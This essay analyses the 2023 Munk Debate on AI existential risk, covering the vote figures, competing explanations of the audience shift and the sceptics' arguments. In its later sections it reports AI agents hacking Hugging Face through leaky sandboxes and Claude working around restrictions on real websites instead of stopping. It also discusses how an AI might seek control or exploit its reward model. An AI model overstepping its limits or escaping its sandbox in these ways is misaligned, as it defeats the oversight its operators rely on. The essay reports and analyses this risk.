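# Karl von Wendt on the 2023 Munk Debate on AI Risk: Why the Audience Moved Towards the Sceptics

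## The debate and what its vote showed

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research threatens humanity's existence. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, and the audience seemed to move slightly towards the sceptics. Three days later Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also explains AI risk to the general public, posted *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) on LessWrong, an online forum where people had been arguing about the dangers of AI for more than a decade. He asked whether Bengio and Tegmark had lost, and what people who share their worry could learn from the debate. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity cannot recover.

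### The motion and the debaters

The debate was part of the Munk Debates, a series that the Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charity, has run in Toronto since 2008. It sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

All four debaters are respected scientists, as Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* explains. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, studies analogical reasoning and complex systems.

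Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and then a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Von Wendt thought the debate was fair and wrote that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, seemed if anything to lean towards the pro side.

Tegmark argued that the chance of catastrophe was above 10%, and that nobody could simply assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would be safe or impossible. Bengio had long thought superintelligence was far off, but changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading large language model (an AI system trained to predict text). LeCun agreed that superintelligence was possible but said that people would keep it under control, and that the danger was comparable to that of an asteroid strike. Mitchell called the threat science fiction. She argued that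 AI would stay below human level for a long time, so even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, was remote.

These summaries rest on a table in von Wendt's post, which listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, writing that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

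Von Wendt described himself as heavily biased. He had expected an easy win for the pro side, which could draw on years of research into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. In his view, the con side offered mostly heuristics, meaning rules of thumb from past experience (people have always feared new technology, and it went well), rather than arguments from how a thing works. He also thought neither LeCun nor Mitchell knew the field's standard ideas. He named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, which a system seeks because they help with many other goals.

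### Two ballots, one of them broken

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds, and 92% said yes. Griffiths called that figure extraordinary and a possible record.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, and the organisers collected votes by email afterwards. One attendee told von Wendt that the voting page would not load, and expected that far fewer people had voted the second time than the first.

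Von Wendt skipped to the end of the video before watching it and saw 61% to 39%. The source of that figure is unclear. A LessWrong commenter noted that it flashed up without explanation after Griffiths had mentioned the technical trouble, and suspected a system artefact or a small sample. The organisers later posted 64% to 36%. Their own page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), reports a win for the con side and a swing of 3 points, meaning the net change in a side's share of the vote between the ballots before and after the debate. Global Nerdy and another LessWrong commenter reported 4 points. Rounding can explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly 4 points, but the rounded figures differ by 3.

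### What a swing of three points can hide

The 3-point swing is the difference between the numbers of people who switched in each direction, so more than 3% of the audience may have changed their opinions. Munk Debates (2023), summarising a report by the Canadian news site The Hub, nevertheless says that "only 3 percent" did. If everyone who voted before the debate also voted after it, anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience could have switched. (For the upper figure, all 33% on the con side cross over and 36% come the other way.) 69% is implausible, but large crossings do cancel out in practice. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes a debate on Western democracy in which 8% of the audience went from for to against and 8% from against to for, so 16% changed sides with no effect on the swing.

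Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, made a related point in a comment to von Wendt. When two thirds of a hall start out in favour, the opponents have twice as many people to win over. Suppose that the same fraction *s* of each side switches. Support for the motion is then

67(1 − *s*) + 33*s* = 67 − 34*s*.

The pro side could have fallen from 67% to 64% even if both pairs of debaters persuaded the same fraction, *s*, of their opponents in the audience. This requires *s* to be 3/34, or about 9%. About 6% of the audience would have left the pro side and about 3% would have joined it, so three times as many people would have changed their minds as in the summary of The Hub's report. A 4-point swing requires an *s* of about 12%, and a fall to the 61% shown on the screen requires about 18%.

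The pro side could have been more persuasive and still lost. If Bengio and Tegmark had won over 12% of their opponents in the audience, and LeCun and Mitchell had won over 10% of theirs, support would still have fallen to 64%.

None of this shows that equal switching happened. Finding out would require the number of voters and a table of first votes against second votes, which a reader named David Shera asked for under Bryan Caplan's 2020 Econlib post about a similar ballot. Neither is public for the AI debate. A two-way ballot also misses people who become less sure without changing sides. One LessWrong commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but he still moved towards Bengio because the con side had only told him things he already believed.

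The failed ballot also means that opinion may not have moved at all. Suppose nobody in a hall of 1,000 people switched, but pro voters answered the email at 88% of the rate of con voters. If half of the 330 con voters and 44% of the 670 pro voters replied, the tally would be 295 pro votes to 165 con, or 64% to 36%. The two response rates differ only slightly, and people who feel that their side did well may be keener to vote. The bias could also have run the other way. If pro voters were keener by the same ratio, true support had dropped to about 61%.

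The fall from 67% to 64% could also be due to chance. If the replies were a random sample of the hall, the usual 95% margin of error around 64% would be 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / *n*), where *n* is the number of replies. That gives about 7 points for 200 replies, 4 for 500 and 3 for 1,000, and somewhat less if the replies covered a large part of the hall. The actual number of replies is unknown, but *China doesn't threaten international liberal order* (Mothership, 2019) reports 1,322 respondents for an earlier Munk debate, where the ballot did not depend on people answering an email later. *Majority of Voters Think AI Presents a Threat to the Workforce* (Emerson College Polling, 2023) reports a survey of 1,015 American voters from the same week as the AI debate, with a stated uncertainty of 3 points. With 500 replies, a 3-point fall would be unremarkable even if nobody had changed their mind,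 and with 1,000 it would be borderline.

Von Wendt suspected that the true shift was larger than the ballot suggested. Part of the audience sat behind the stage, in view of the camera, and when he counted their raised hands he got almost a tie. Griffiths's remarks also gave him the impression that there was no clear majority in the hall. If the same fraction *s* of each side had switched, support for the motion would have been 67 − 34*s* percent, which equals 50 only if half of each side switched. Equal switching is therefore a poor explanation for a tie, and a real tie would mean that LeCun and Mitchell had been much more persuasive than their opponents. But the people behind the stage were a small part of the audience and not a random sample. The email ballot was also a poor measurement, though it probably reached more of the hall.

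### How the result compares with other Munk debates

Three points is a small swing for this series. Between 2008 and November 2026 the organisers scored 32 other debates, and the median swing in those was 6 points. Nineteen moved the audience more than the AI debate did, and twelve moved it less. The largest swing, 28 points, happened twice.

The series has had trouble with its vote counts before. In November 2018 Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, argued against the commentator David Frum that the future of Western politics is populist. It was the first time the organisers had used electronic voting instead of paper ballots, Griffiths told HuffPost Canada (2018), and the screen at the end put Bannon ahead by 57% to 43%. An operator had brought up the wrong slide, and the 57% were the people who had said at the start that they were open to changing their minds. Munk Debates' *The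 Rise of Populism Debate* (2018) gives the corrected result as 28% to 72% and calls the debate a draw. The first tally of the 2019 debate on China was also wrong, and Munk Debates' *China Debate* (2019) gives a corrected result of a 2-point swing to the con side. Given that record, an unexplained 61% on a screen minutes after the voting system failed deserves very little weight.

In both cases, reporters mistook the net change for the number of people who had changed their minds. Mothership took the 2-point swing on China to mean that about 25 people had changed their minds. iNFOnews.ca reported that no one had changed their mind at the Bannon debate, although only 88% of online viewers said their opinion had not changed.

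Figures from both ballots are available for five other Munk debates. The 2016 numbers come from Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate* (2016). For the debate on political correctness, Hot Air's *The Munk Debate* (2022) gives the con side's lead as 28 points before and 40 after, which is enough to calculate each side's share. The China figures come from Liu's *Misunderstanding, lack of confidence behind 'China threat' illusion*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The 2022 result comes from *Mainstream Media Slain in Canada* by the journalist Matt Taibbi, who was on the winning side.

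| Motion | For, before | For, after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump can make America great again (2016) | 14% | 20% | Against the initial majority |
| What you call political correctness, I call progress (2018) | 36% | 30% | Towards it |
| The future of Western politics is populist, not liberal (2018) | 28% | 28% | None |
| China is a threat to the liberal international order (2019) | 76% | 74% | Against it |
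| Don't trust mainstream media (2022) | 48% | 67% | Against it |
| AI research and development poses an existential threat (2023) | 67% | 64% | Against it |

Taibbi called his own result a swing of 39%, which is the relative gain from 48% to 67%. Measured in percentage points, as the AI debate's swing was, it is 19 points.

The high share of people who said they were open to persuasion in 2023 was a poor guide to how far the vote would move. In 2018, 57% said they were open and the total did not move. In 2022, 82% said so and the vote swung by 19 points. In 2023, 92% said so and it swung by 3.

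### Do audiences turn against the initial majority?

In four of the six debates in the table, the audience moved against the side that began ahead. Six debates are far too few to establish a pattern, but Intelligence Squared US (now called Open to Debate) has a larger set of results. It also polls its audience twice and gives the win to the side that gains more.

The economist Robin Hanson compiled the results of the first 27 Intelligence Squared debates after he debated Caplan, whose side had started as the strong favourite and lost ground. He reported in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on Overcoming Bias, that the side that started behind almost always gained a lot. He advised any side the audience already favours to avoid debating. One weakness of this evidence is that Intelligence Squared offers an "undecided" option, and undecided people tend to pick a side by the end, so both sides can gain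 at once.

Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, avoided most of that problem by counting only decided votes. Across 119 debates, he found that popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it. This tendency was strongest on science and technology and much weaker on politics and economics, where a popular position was as likely to gain as an unpopular one. The average shift towards the winner was 10.3 points, and on science and technology the median was 15.3. If the AI debate had been an Intelligence Squared debate, one would have expected the pro side to lose ground, probably more than it did.

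A third analysis, *Winning a Debate*, covers 88 debates and includes data on individual switches. In seven of them, at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start, as in Toronto, and the side against the motion won six. A fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Chance would produce the result for the 11 debates that began at 55% or more less than one time in 200, but the author chose that cut-off after looking at the data and warned against relying on it. No similar trend appeared when the side against the motion began far ahead.

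The data on individual switches also illustrate Wiblin's arithmetic. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side for the motion won over 44% of its opponents, lost only 26% of its supporters to them, and did better among the undecided. It still ended a point down while the other side gained ten, because it had started with 57% of the audience and the other side with 25%. In six of the 88 debates, the official winner was the less persuasive side by this measure.

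The three analyses all draw on one series with one kind of audience, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence. Still, Caplan, writing at Econlib just after winning a debate under these rules, pointed out that part of the effect can be established without data, because someone who defends a position that nobody in the room holds cannot lose.

Arguing against a motion is less clearly an advantage in itself. Con sides have won 19 of the other Munk debates and pro sides 11, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. At the Soho Forum, a New York debate series, the side against the resolution won 22 times and the side for it 15 times (Mart, 2020, *Winning a Debate at The Soho Forum*). But at Intelligence Squared, the side for the motion won 60 of the 118 debates used in *Winning on the Merits* (2017).

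When Wiblin suggested that the audience might just have drifted away from its starting majority, von Wendt answered that he had thought of something similar, but that the exact size of the shift was not important to him. He compared the situation to telling people that their building is on fire, that the alarm has failed and that they should leave immediately. If a discussion follows and even a small fraction of them decide to stay, he wrote, you have lost.

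Unlike the swing, that test measures whether the warning got through. The pro side needed to gain ground and there is no sign that it did, so von Wendt had reason to be disappointed. But the test assumes that the danger is real, which was the question under debate. A listener who agreed with LeCun could describe the same 3 points as a few people being rightly reassured. Hardly anyone could pass the test, moreover, when two of the four speakers spend the evening arguing that there is no sign of danger.

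## Von Wendt's explanation and its rivals

Von Wendt wrote in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the change in the vote could well be a random error. He nevertheless assumed that Bengio and Tegmark had been less convincing than he had hoped, and looked for reasons in how the four speakers came across next to each other. He called his explanation "highly speculative", and later told someone who had been in the hall that he was not sure it was correct.

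### LeCun as the moderate

Von Wendt's explanation starts from his table of the speakers' positions. Seven of its ten rows are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a superintelligence would seek power. Tegmark and Bengio answer yes to all seven. LeCun and Mitchell both answer no to six, and disagree only on whether superintelligence is possible in the foreseeable future. But their reasons differ almost everywhere. Asked about malicious people using AI, LeCun expected the good guys to have better AI, while Mitchell thought AI would not make existing threats much worse. On AI that escapes control, LeCun answered that nobody would build an unsafe system, and Mitchell answered that AI would stay below human level for a long time.

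Bengio's correction slightly weakens the evidence that he and Tegmark thought alike. His 10% to 50% was for superhuman AI, so the table has no estimate of existential risk from him.

Von Wendt suggested that disagreement within the con side helped it. Mitchell repeatedly called her opponents' fears unscientific and speculative. This may have shifted the audience's Overton window (the range of opinions that people treat as respectable) until it seemed possible that Bengio and Tegmark, despite their credentials, were "somehow deluded". LeCun then looked reasonable by comparison. He accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous, and denied only that anyone would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. This put him between Mitchell and the pro side, where undecided people may have settled. He also neither attacked anyone nor was attacked, which may have added to his credibility.

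The two-way ballot makes this more plausible. LeCun agreed with much of what the pro side said, but anyone who moved to his position had to vote against the motion. A shift towards the middle would therefore have looked like a shift to the con side.

Bengio did challenge LeCun, though. *Munk Debate on AI*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, quotes him telling LeCun that his proposals for making AI safe implied there was a problem to fix. Von Wendt may have meant only personal attacks, and Bengio's objection was polite, but it was aimed directly at LeCun's supposedly comfortable position.

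His view of Mitchell also makes the explanation hard to test. He thought her dismissiveness had helped LeCun and had probably hurt her own reputation, which would be consistent with the audience either disliking her or taking her side.

### What the audience had heard before

Von Wendt also gave a reason unrelated to how the speakers were paired. Mitchell used rules of thumb that almost everyone knows, such as not trusting the media when they hype a problem. Bengio and Tegmark used plain language, but he thought their arguments were probably still difficult for people hearing them for the first time. The debate could have seemed balanced to those listeners, though he found it obvious that only one side was arguing from science and reason.

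Jonah Wilberg, a commenter on LessWrong, suspected the reverse. He had the impression that the mainstream press had recently explained the case for existential risk in some detail, while many articles reduced the case against it to the complaint that talking about existential risk distracts from nearer problems. People who had followed that coverage would have already known the pro side's arguments and heard detailed objections for the first time. A very slight move towards the con side would then make sense, even if the pro side's arguments were strong.

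The two men agree about which way the audience moved but disagree about what it already knew. Two thirds of the hall voted for the motion before anyone had spoken, which favours Wilberg a little, since at least the conclusion cannot have been strange to them. But another LessWrong commenter wondered whether that 67% reflected any opinion about AI. People might just think that new technology is frightening and needs regulation, in which case a debate about gene editing or nanotechnology would have begun with about the same figure. The commenter also guessed that people without a strong opinion will drift towards 50/50 when they hear two pairs of equally smart-sounding people disagree, whatever the arguments are.

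### Perhaps the con side argued better

Von Wendt's reasons all explain why a weak case might have sounded strong, but one commenter on LessWrong did not accept that the sceptics' case was weak. The commenter thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, among them that AI would probably help against other existential risks and that intelligence does not seem to go with a hunger for power. The commenter also thought that Bengio had made a few good points, for example that language models had improved faster than most people expected and so left less time to adapt, but that Tegmark had relied on appeals to authority and on shifting the burden of proof. The commenter was as surprised by von Wendt's summary as von Wendt had been by the vote, and took it as a sign that LessWrong was an echo chamber that made its members worse at judging this subject.

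Von Wendt had supplied some of the evidence for that charge himself. He admitted that he was heavily biased and had expected an easy win, and he wrote that he would have counted himself among the 8% of people who were unwilling to change their minds. When a shocked reader called this attitude corrosive, he replied that he had put it sloppily. He had meant that he knew the speakers' views and did not expect to hear anything that would change his mind, although an astonishing new insight might have done so. That position is sensible, but someone who holds it will see a vote for the other side as a mistake that needs explaining. The debate did improve his opinion of LeCun.

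The critic preferred the con side's points but moved towards Bengio anyway, which counts against the idea that the better arguments won the votes.

Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), also sided with the con team, but preferred Mitchell to LeCun. They strongly agreed with her that scenarios of misguided superintelligence had no support in AI as it existed. They thought Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism by which AI would kill everyone, and Bengio had no evidence that machines would develop a desire to preserve themselves. They found LeCun too broad and short of specifics. If many people in the hall reacted like Scarfe and Foster, Mitchell won the votes directly, and von Wendt was wrong to cast her as the extremist who made LeCun look good.

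### Or the pro side debated badly

Von Wendt had also posted his piece on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. A self-described sceptic about AI doom replied there that Bengio, who argued the other side, was the best of the four speakers. The sceptic praised him for staying calm, stressing his own uncertainty and concentrating on malicious people misusing AI, which the sceptic considered the most convincing part of the case for AI risk. The sceptic thought LeCun did better than expected, but might have misled people by not mentioning that his plan for controllable AI was speculative. Mitchell, in the sceptic's view, made some good arguments but seemed underprepared.

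The sceptic criticised Tegmark most harshly, for leaning on authority and unsupported speculation and for not really answering his opponents in his rebuttal. Tegmark also kept asking the others for probabilities. Effective altruists do this all the time, but the sceptic thought it annoys outsiders and is barely an argument. He also used "alignment" and "safety" in ways that would not have been obvious to an onlooker. Another EA Forum commenter, who wanted the pro side to do better in future debates, also thought Tegmark probably came across as the weak link and as less fluent than the rest.

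The reviewers disagreed about Mitchell's manner. Von Wendt found her arrogant and dismissive, because calling an opponent's view ungrounded speculation disqualifies it without an argument. The sceptic on the EA Forum thought she had stated her honest opinion politely and had given arguments for it. A LessWrong commenter who mostly agreed with von Wendt nevertheless thought her conduct had helped her, since the average person takes confidence as a good sign. Because people who heard the same words judged her so differently, any claim about how she came across to the audience in the hall should be cautious.

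The same LessWrong commenter thought the pro side had missed chances. For example, when Mitchell said that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret people's goals, Bengio or Tegmark could have answered that it might understand those goals perfectly but not care about them.

The economist Joshua Gans, who saw the debate, wrote the next day in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that he had firmly opposed the motion beforehand and still did. He found all four debaters "too superficial" to move him in either direction, and none of them gave his own three reasons for rejecting the motion. He thought Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised, and that their remaining disagreement was one of optimism against pessimism, with no solid evidence to settle it.

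Gans's reaction is also slight evidence against von Wendt's account of LeCun. On that account, LeCun's assurance that engineers would put in the safeguards appealed to the undecided. But it made Gans, who attended the debate and was on LeCun's side, "very nervous" about trusting scientists to sort out the problems. He is only one listener, though, and his worry was about the short term, not superintelligence.

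### Four speakers and several questions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who firmly supported the pro side, published his own analysis two days after von Wendt's, having shown von Wendt a draft. He thought the speakers had spent much of the evening talking past each other and listed five ways they did so.

LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to acknowledge the risk to solve it. Byrnes compared this with fires in a city. An outside observer may conclude that fires are not a huge problem because they rarely spread, but the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, thinks about the danger constantly. Wilberg was not sure the comparison fitted, since LeCun believes he knows roughly how to put the fires out, which makes him more like a fire chief who finds the job easy. Byrnes replied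 with a parody of LeCun's view, in which humanity would go extinct if everyone jumped off a cliff at once, but nobody needs a movement or a law against it because it is never going to happen. Byrnes considered this disagreement the least important of his five explanations.

Timelines caused more trouble. The motion gives no date and mentions no particular technology, yet all four speakers and the moderator argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models would lead to it. As Byrnes understood them, Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might come in 5 to 20 years and saw language models as a good reason to think so. LeCun gave the same range for human-level AI but expected it to come from other research, such as his own. Mitchell expected neither route to work in the foreseeable future. An audience member who came to doubt that GPT-4's successors would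 become superintelligent might have switched to the con side for that reason alone. But Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an "existential threat". He was annoyed with Bengio for coming close to conceding that the danger had to be less than 20 years away to be worth worrying about. The critic who had complained of an echo chamber also heard Bengio say that he would side with Mitchell if he thought the danger was decades or centuries off. That may be what Gans had noticed.

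Byrnes also thought both sides chose arguments partly for the impression they made. Calling a scenario science fiction, for instance, makes the people who fear it look silly, whether or not it could happen. He thought this was probably a good way to win a debate but a poor way to find out what is true. This is the closest he came to von Wendt's explanation, though von Wendt saw the tactic on only one side.

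His remaining complaints were about changes of subject. Everyone on stage moved from whether AI is dangerous to what governments should do about it, as if believing in a big problem meant wanting a big ban. Byrnes thought the risk was very large but was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs, just as he thinks alcoholism is a big problem but does not want Prohibition back. Mitchell also argued, in both her opening and closing statements, that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms such as misinformation and bias. That would be a good reason to dislike the debate, but it concerns which problems deserve priority, not whether the motion is true.

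According to *Munk Debate on AI*, the problem was the motion, which left almost nothing to argue about when taken literally. Tegmark said that his side was only arguing that "the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun called the risk negligible, so their positions barely conflicted. The post proposes motions about what to do instead, such as slowing AI research for the sake of humanity, or open-sourcing the most advanced models. Byrnes wanted to keep policy out of the argument, whereas this post would make it central, but under either plan the audience would have known what it was voting on. The machine learning researcher David Krueger thought the pro side could have dealt with the problem by explaining at the start of the debate that it had to prove very little.

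The October 2025 post also takes the opposite view from von Wendt on the disagreements within the con side. Its author thinks the debate would have been more interesting if LeCun had been paired with someone who also thought AGI could easily be made safe and could argue for that.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Apart from von Wendt and Wilberg, most of these people were judging the debate rather than explaining the vote. But each judgement could also help explain the vote, if the voters saw the debate the same way.

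| Account | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| LeCun looked moderate beside Mitchell (von Wendt) | Switchers name LeCun as the reason, and fewer people switch when a milder sceptic takes Mitchell's place |
| The con side's arguments were new (Wilberg) | Switchers had followed the news about AI and had rarely met a detailed objection |
| The con side argued better (the LessWrong critic, and MLST on Mitchell) | People who only read a transcript move as far as the hall did |
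| Tegmark debated badly (the EA Forum sceptic) | Bengio holds his votes with a different partner |
| Nobody said enough to convince anyone (Gans) | Very few people switch in either direction |
| The speakers answered different questions (Byrnes) | Some people change their vote but not their estimate of the danger |
| Any two credible teams pull an audience towards 50/50 | Debates on other unfamiliar technologies move in the same way |

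Nobody collected any of this information. The organisers asked only for a yes or a no, and every explanation in the table is compatible with a small net movement towards the con side. Several could be true at once, since different listeners may have switched for different reasons.

The published reactions cannot show why the listeners von Wendt was writing about moved from the pro side to the con side, mainly because none of the reviewers reported making that move. The reviewers already knew the arguments and mostly held firm opinions, and apart from Gans hardly any of them are known to have been in the hall. They also disagree about who did well.

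A swing of three points is too small to need von Wendt's theory that Mitchell made LeCun look moderate. If the audience really ended almost evenly split, his explanation would be a serious candidate, but so would the one he hardly considered, that LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments.

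## The sceptics' objections and the replies to them

LeCun and Mitchell rejected the motion for different reasons, so a good reply to one may not answer the other. Both explained their views at length to Griffiths in interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before the debate.

### Safety as an engineering problem

LeCun told Griffiths that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said nobody had yet invented the design that would reach human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and make them smarter step by step. He said that if they could not make such a machine safe, they would not build it. He cited the precedent of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in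 the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous.

In the exchange that *Munk Debate on AI* quotes, Bengio pointed out that proposing safety solutions means admitting there is a problem. LeCun could accept this and still expect engineers to solve it, as they solved the safety problems of jets. In the comments under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt agreed with LeCun's intention not to build anything uncontrollable and called it the only hope, but he was not sure he trusted humanity, including Meta, to stick to it. Krueger gave an economic reason for the same doubt, arguing that companies will spend too little on protection against extinction because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays.

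Byrnes criticised the engineering of LeCun's published design for more capable AI in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In this design, the machine's drives come from a fixed module that takes the state of the world as input and outputs a single number, the machine's discomfort. The machine chooses actions that it predicts will keep this number low in the long run. LeCun suggested building in hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure in human company and discomfort at human suffering.

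Byrnes argued that hunger alone could cause trouble, because a machine that works out that people might not recharge it has a reason to make sure it never depends on them. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity would not help much. Curiosity may be necessary for the machine to work at all, and almost any strong aim, even designing a better solar cell, gives a machine similar reasons to keep control of its situation.

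The social drives are supposed to prevent this, but LeCun's paper covers them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He imagined people scoring video frames from 1 to 10 for things like human joy, praise and pain, and a neural network learning to reproduce the scores. A machine that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips might get top scores for joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. The training frames wouldn't have included a scene like that, so nobody knows how the network would rate it. And because the machine is searching for the plans with the best ratings, it will tend to find the cases that the network gets wrong.

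This shows that LeCun had given no good reason to expect obedience, but it leaves open whether his design could be made obedient. Byrnes calls this an open problem and works on it full-time. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests changes that might meet Byrnes's objections. LeCun admitted to The Hub that nobody had built his solution, "so we don't know if it works", which is a large gap in his argument that nobody needs to worry.

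Events in 2026 tested his other assumption, that people would be careful. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the cause. But in 2023 the sandbox was one of his safeguards, and he had told Griffiths that dangerous machines would not come about "just because we are careless". His step-by-step method allows for accidents that people learn from, so the hack does not refute it, but it counts against his confidence in the people applying it.

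### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun thinks people want to dominate each other because evolution made them a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees. He told Griffiths that orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody", and that engineers can therefore build intelligent machines without that desire. He added that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead. Von Wendt replied that the smartest species holds power even if its smartest members do not.

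The orangutan example is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but Bengio's argument in his interview with The Hub relies only on instrumental goals. A machine that has to stay in operation has a reason to control its surroundings, including people. Tegmark told Griffiths that people had driven species extinct as a by-product of clearing rainforest for money.

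A mild version of this behaviour has since occurred in practice. Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and completing a task by forbidden means falls well short of seeking power. But Claude worked around these restrictions without anyone having given it a drive to dominate.

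Gans's replies to Bengio are better than the orangutan argument, because he assumes that a superintelligence exists and asks what it would do. He argues that fighting people would use up resources, and that there are far more resources off the Earth than on it. A patient machine that could not yet predict what it might need would have reason to leave the Earth intact. It would also have to make sure it could control any upgrade to itself, which would slow it down. And if superintelligences regularly destroyed their makers and spread through space, someone should have seen an alien one by now.

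Gans allows, however, that a superintelligence might control people without killing them, and that they might not notice. If they could never regain control, that would still be an existential risk. His first argument is therefore a reason to think extinction less likely, but it leaves much of the motion unrefuted.

### Better AI in better hands

When Griffiths asked about malicious users, LeCun said that the good people were "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and would have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

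Byrnes replied that LeCun's argument assumes someone knows how to make a powerful AI that is good. If nobody has solved alignment, the good people have no such AI to defend them. The argument works better against people who misuse obedient AI, but even then, the defenders' greater money and numbers may not be enough if attacking is much easier than defending. Mitchell told The Hub that malicious use was the only plausible route to existential risk. She relied on society's resilience to stop it, since its many institutions and technologies give some protection against a sudden shock.

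### Is human-level AI too remote to plan for?

On stage, Mitchell accepted that AI had made "incredible advances" but called emerging superintelligence an unfounded speculation. She told The Hub that people learn by acting on the world from infancy and that much of what they learn never gets written down, whereas language models only learn passively from text. She also said that the models have no desires and that reporters exaggerate what they do. The *New York Times*, for example, had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 "couldn't access the web even".

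Byrnes agreed with her that language models were a dead end, but he didn't think this made the danger remote. Other researchers were working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and learning through a body, and he thought nobody could be 99% sure that all of them would fail for 30 years. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was obscure and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. He also considered 30 years part of the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for pensions, infrastructure and the climate. Bengio told The Hub that work had to start now whether the danger was three years away or 30. That is hard to reconcile with the concession listeners thought they heard from him on stage.

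Mitchell also wanted scientific evidence for the threat. Byrnes answered that if astronomers saw an alien fleet approaching, nobody could produce a tested model of the risk, but nobody would call it negligible. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the astronomers can already see the fleet, and Mitchell's complaint was that nobody had seen anything comparable in AI.

They have seen much more since. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models succeeded half the time at some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could evidently do more on the internet than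 GPT-4 could when Mitchell checked the CAPTCHA story.

This does not strictly refute Mitchell, since she named no date, and skill at mathematics and software does not cover the full range of human abilities. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, writes that he and Mitchell now have mixed feelings about an AI test they both used to like, a reminder that high scores can mislead. The writer Cal Newport still holds a version of Mitchell's position. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that superintelligence may be impossible and, if it is possible, is many key innovations away. He dismisses the idea that AI will make those innovations itself, saying futurists have been claiming this since the 1960s.

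LeCun made a similar point in Seoul in October 2026, saying that AI was still only replaying knowledge that people had accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). Those are two of the main skills needed for AI research, so progress in them makes Newport's dismissal less convincing. Mitchell's view that human-level AI was too remote to plan for was reasonable in 2023, but it is much harder to defend now, even though AI does not yet match people at everything.

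### LeCun's five-year bet

LeCun did give a date for one prediction, telling Griffiths, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear." (An autoregressive model writes text by predicting each piece from the ones before it.) He expected people to replace them with systems that could reason and plan and were easier to control. The LessWrong critic who preferred the con side's arguments praised LeCun for also making such a concrete prediction in the debate.

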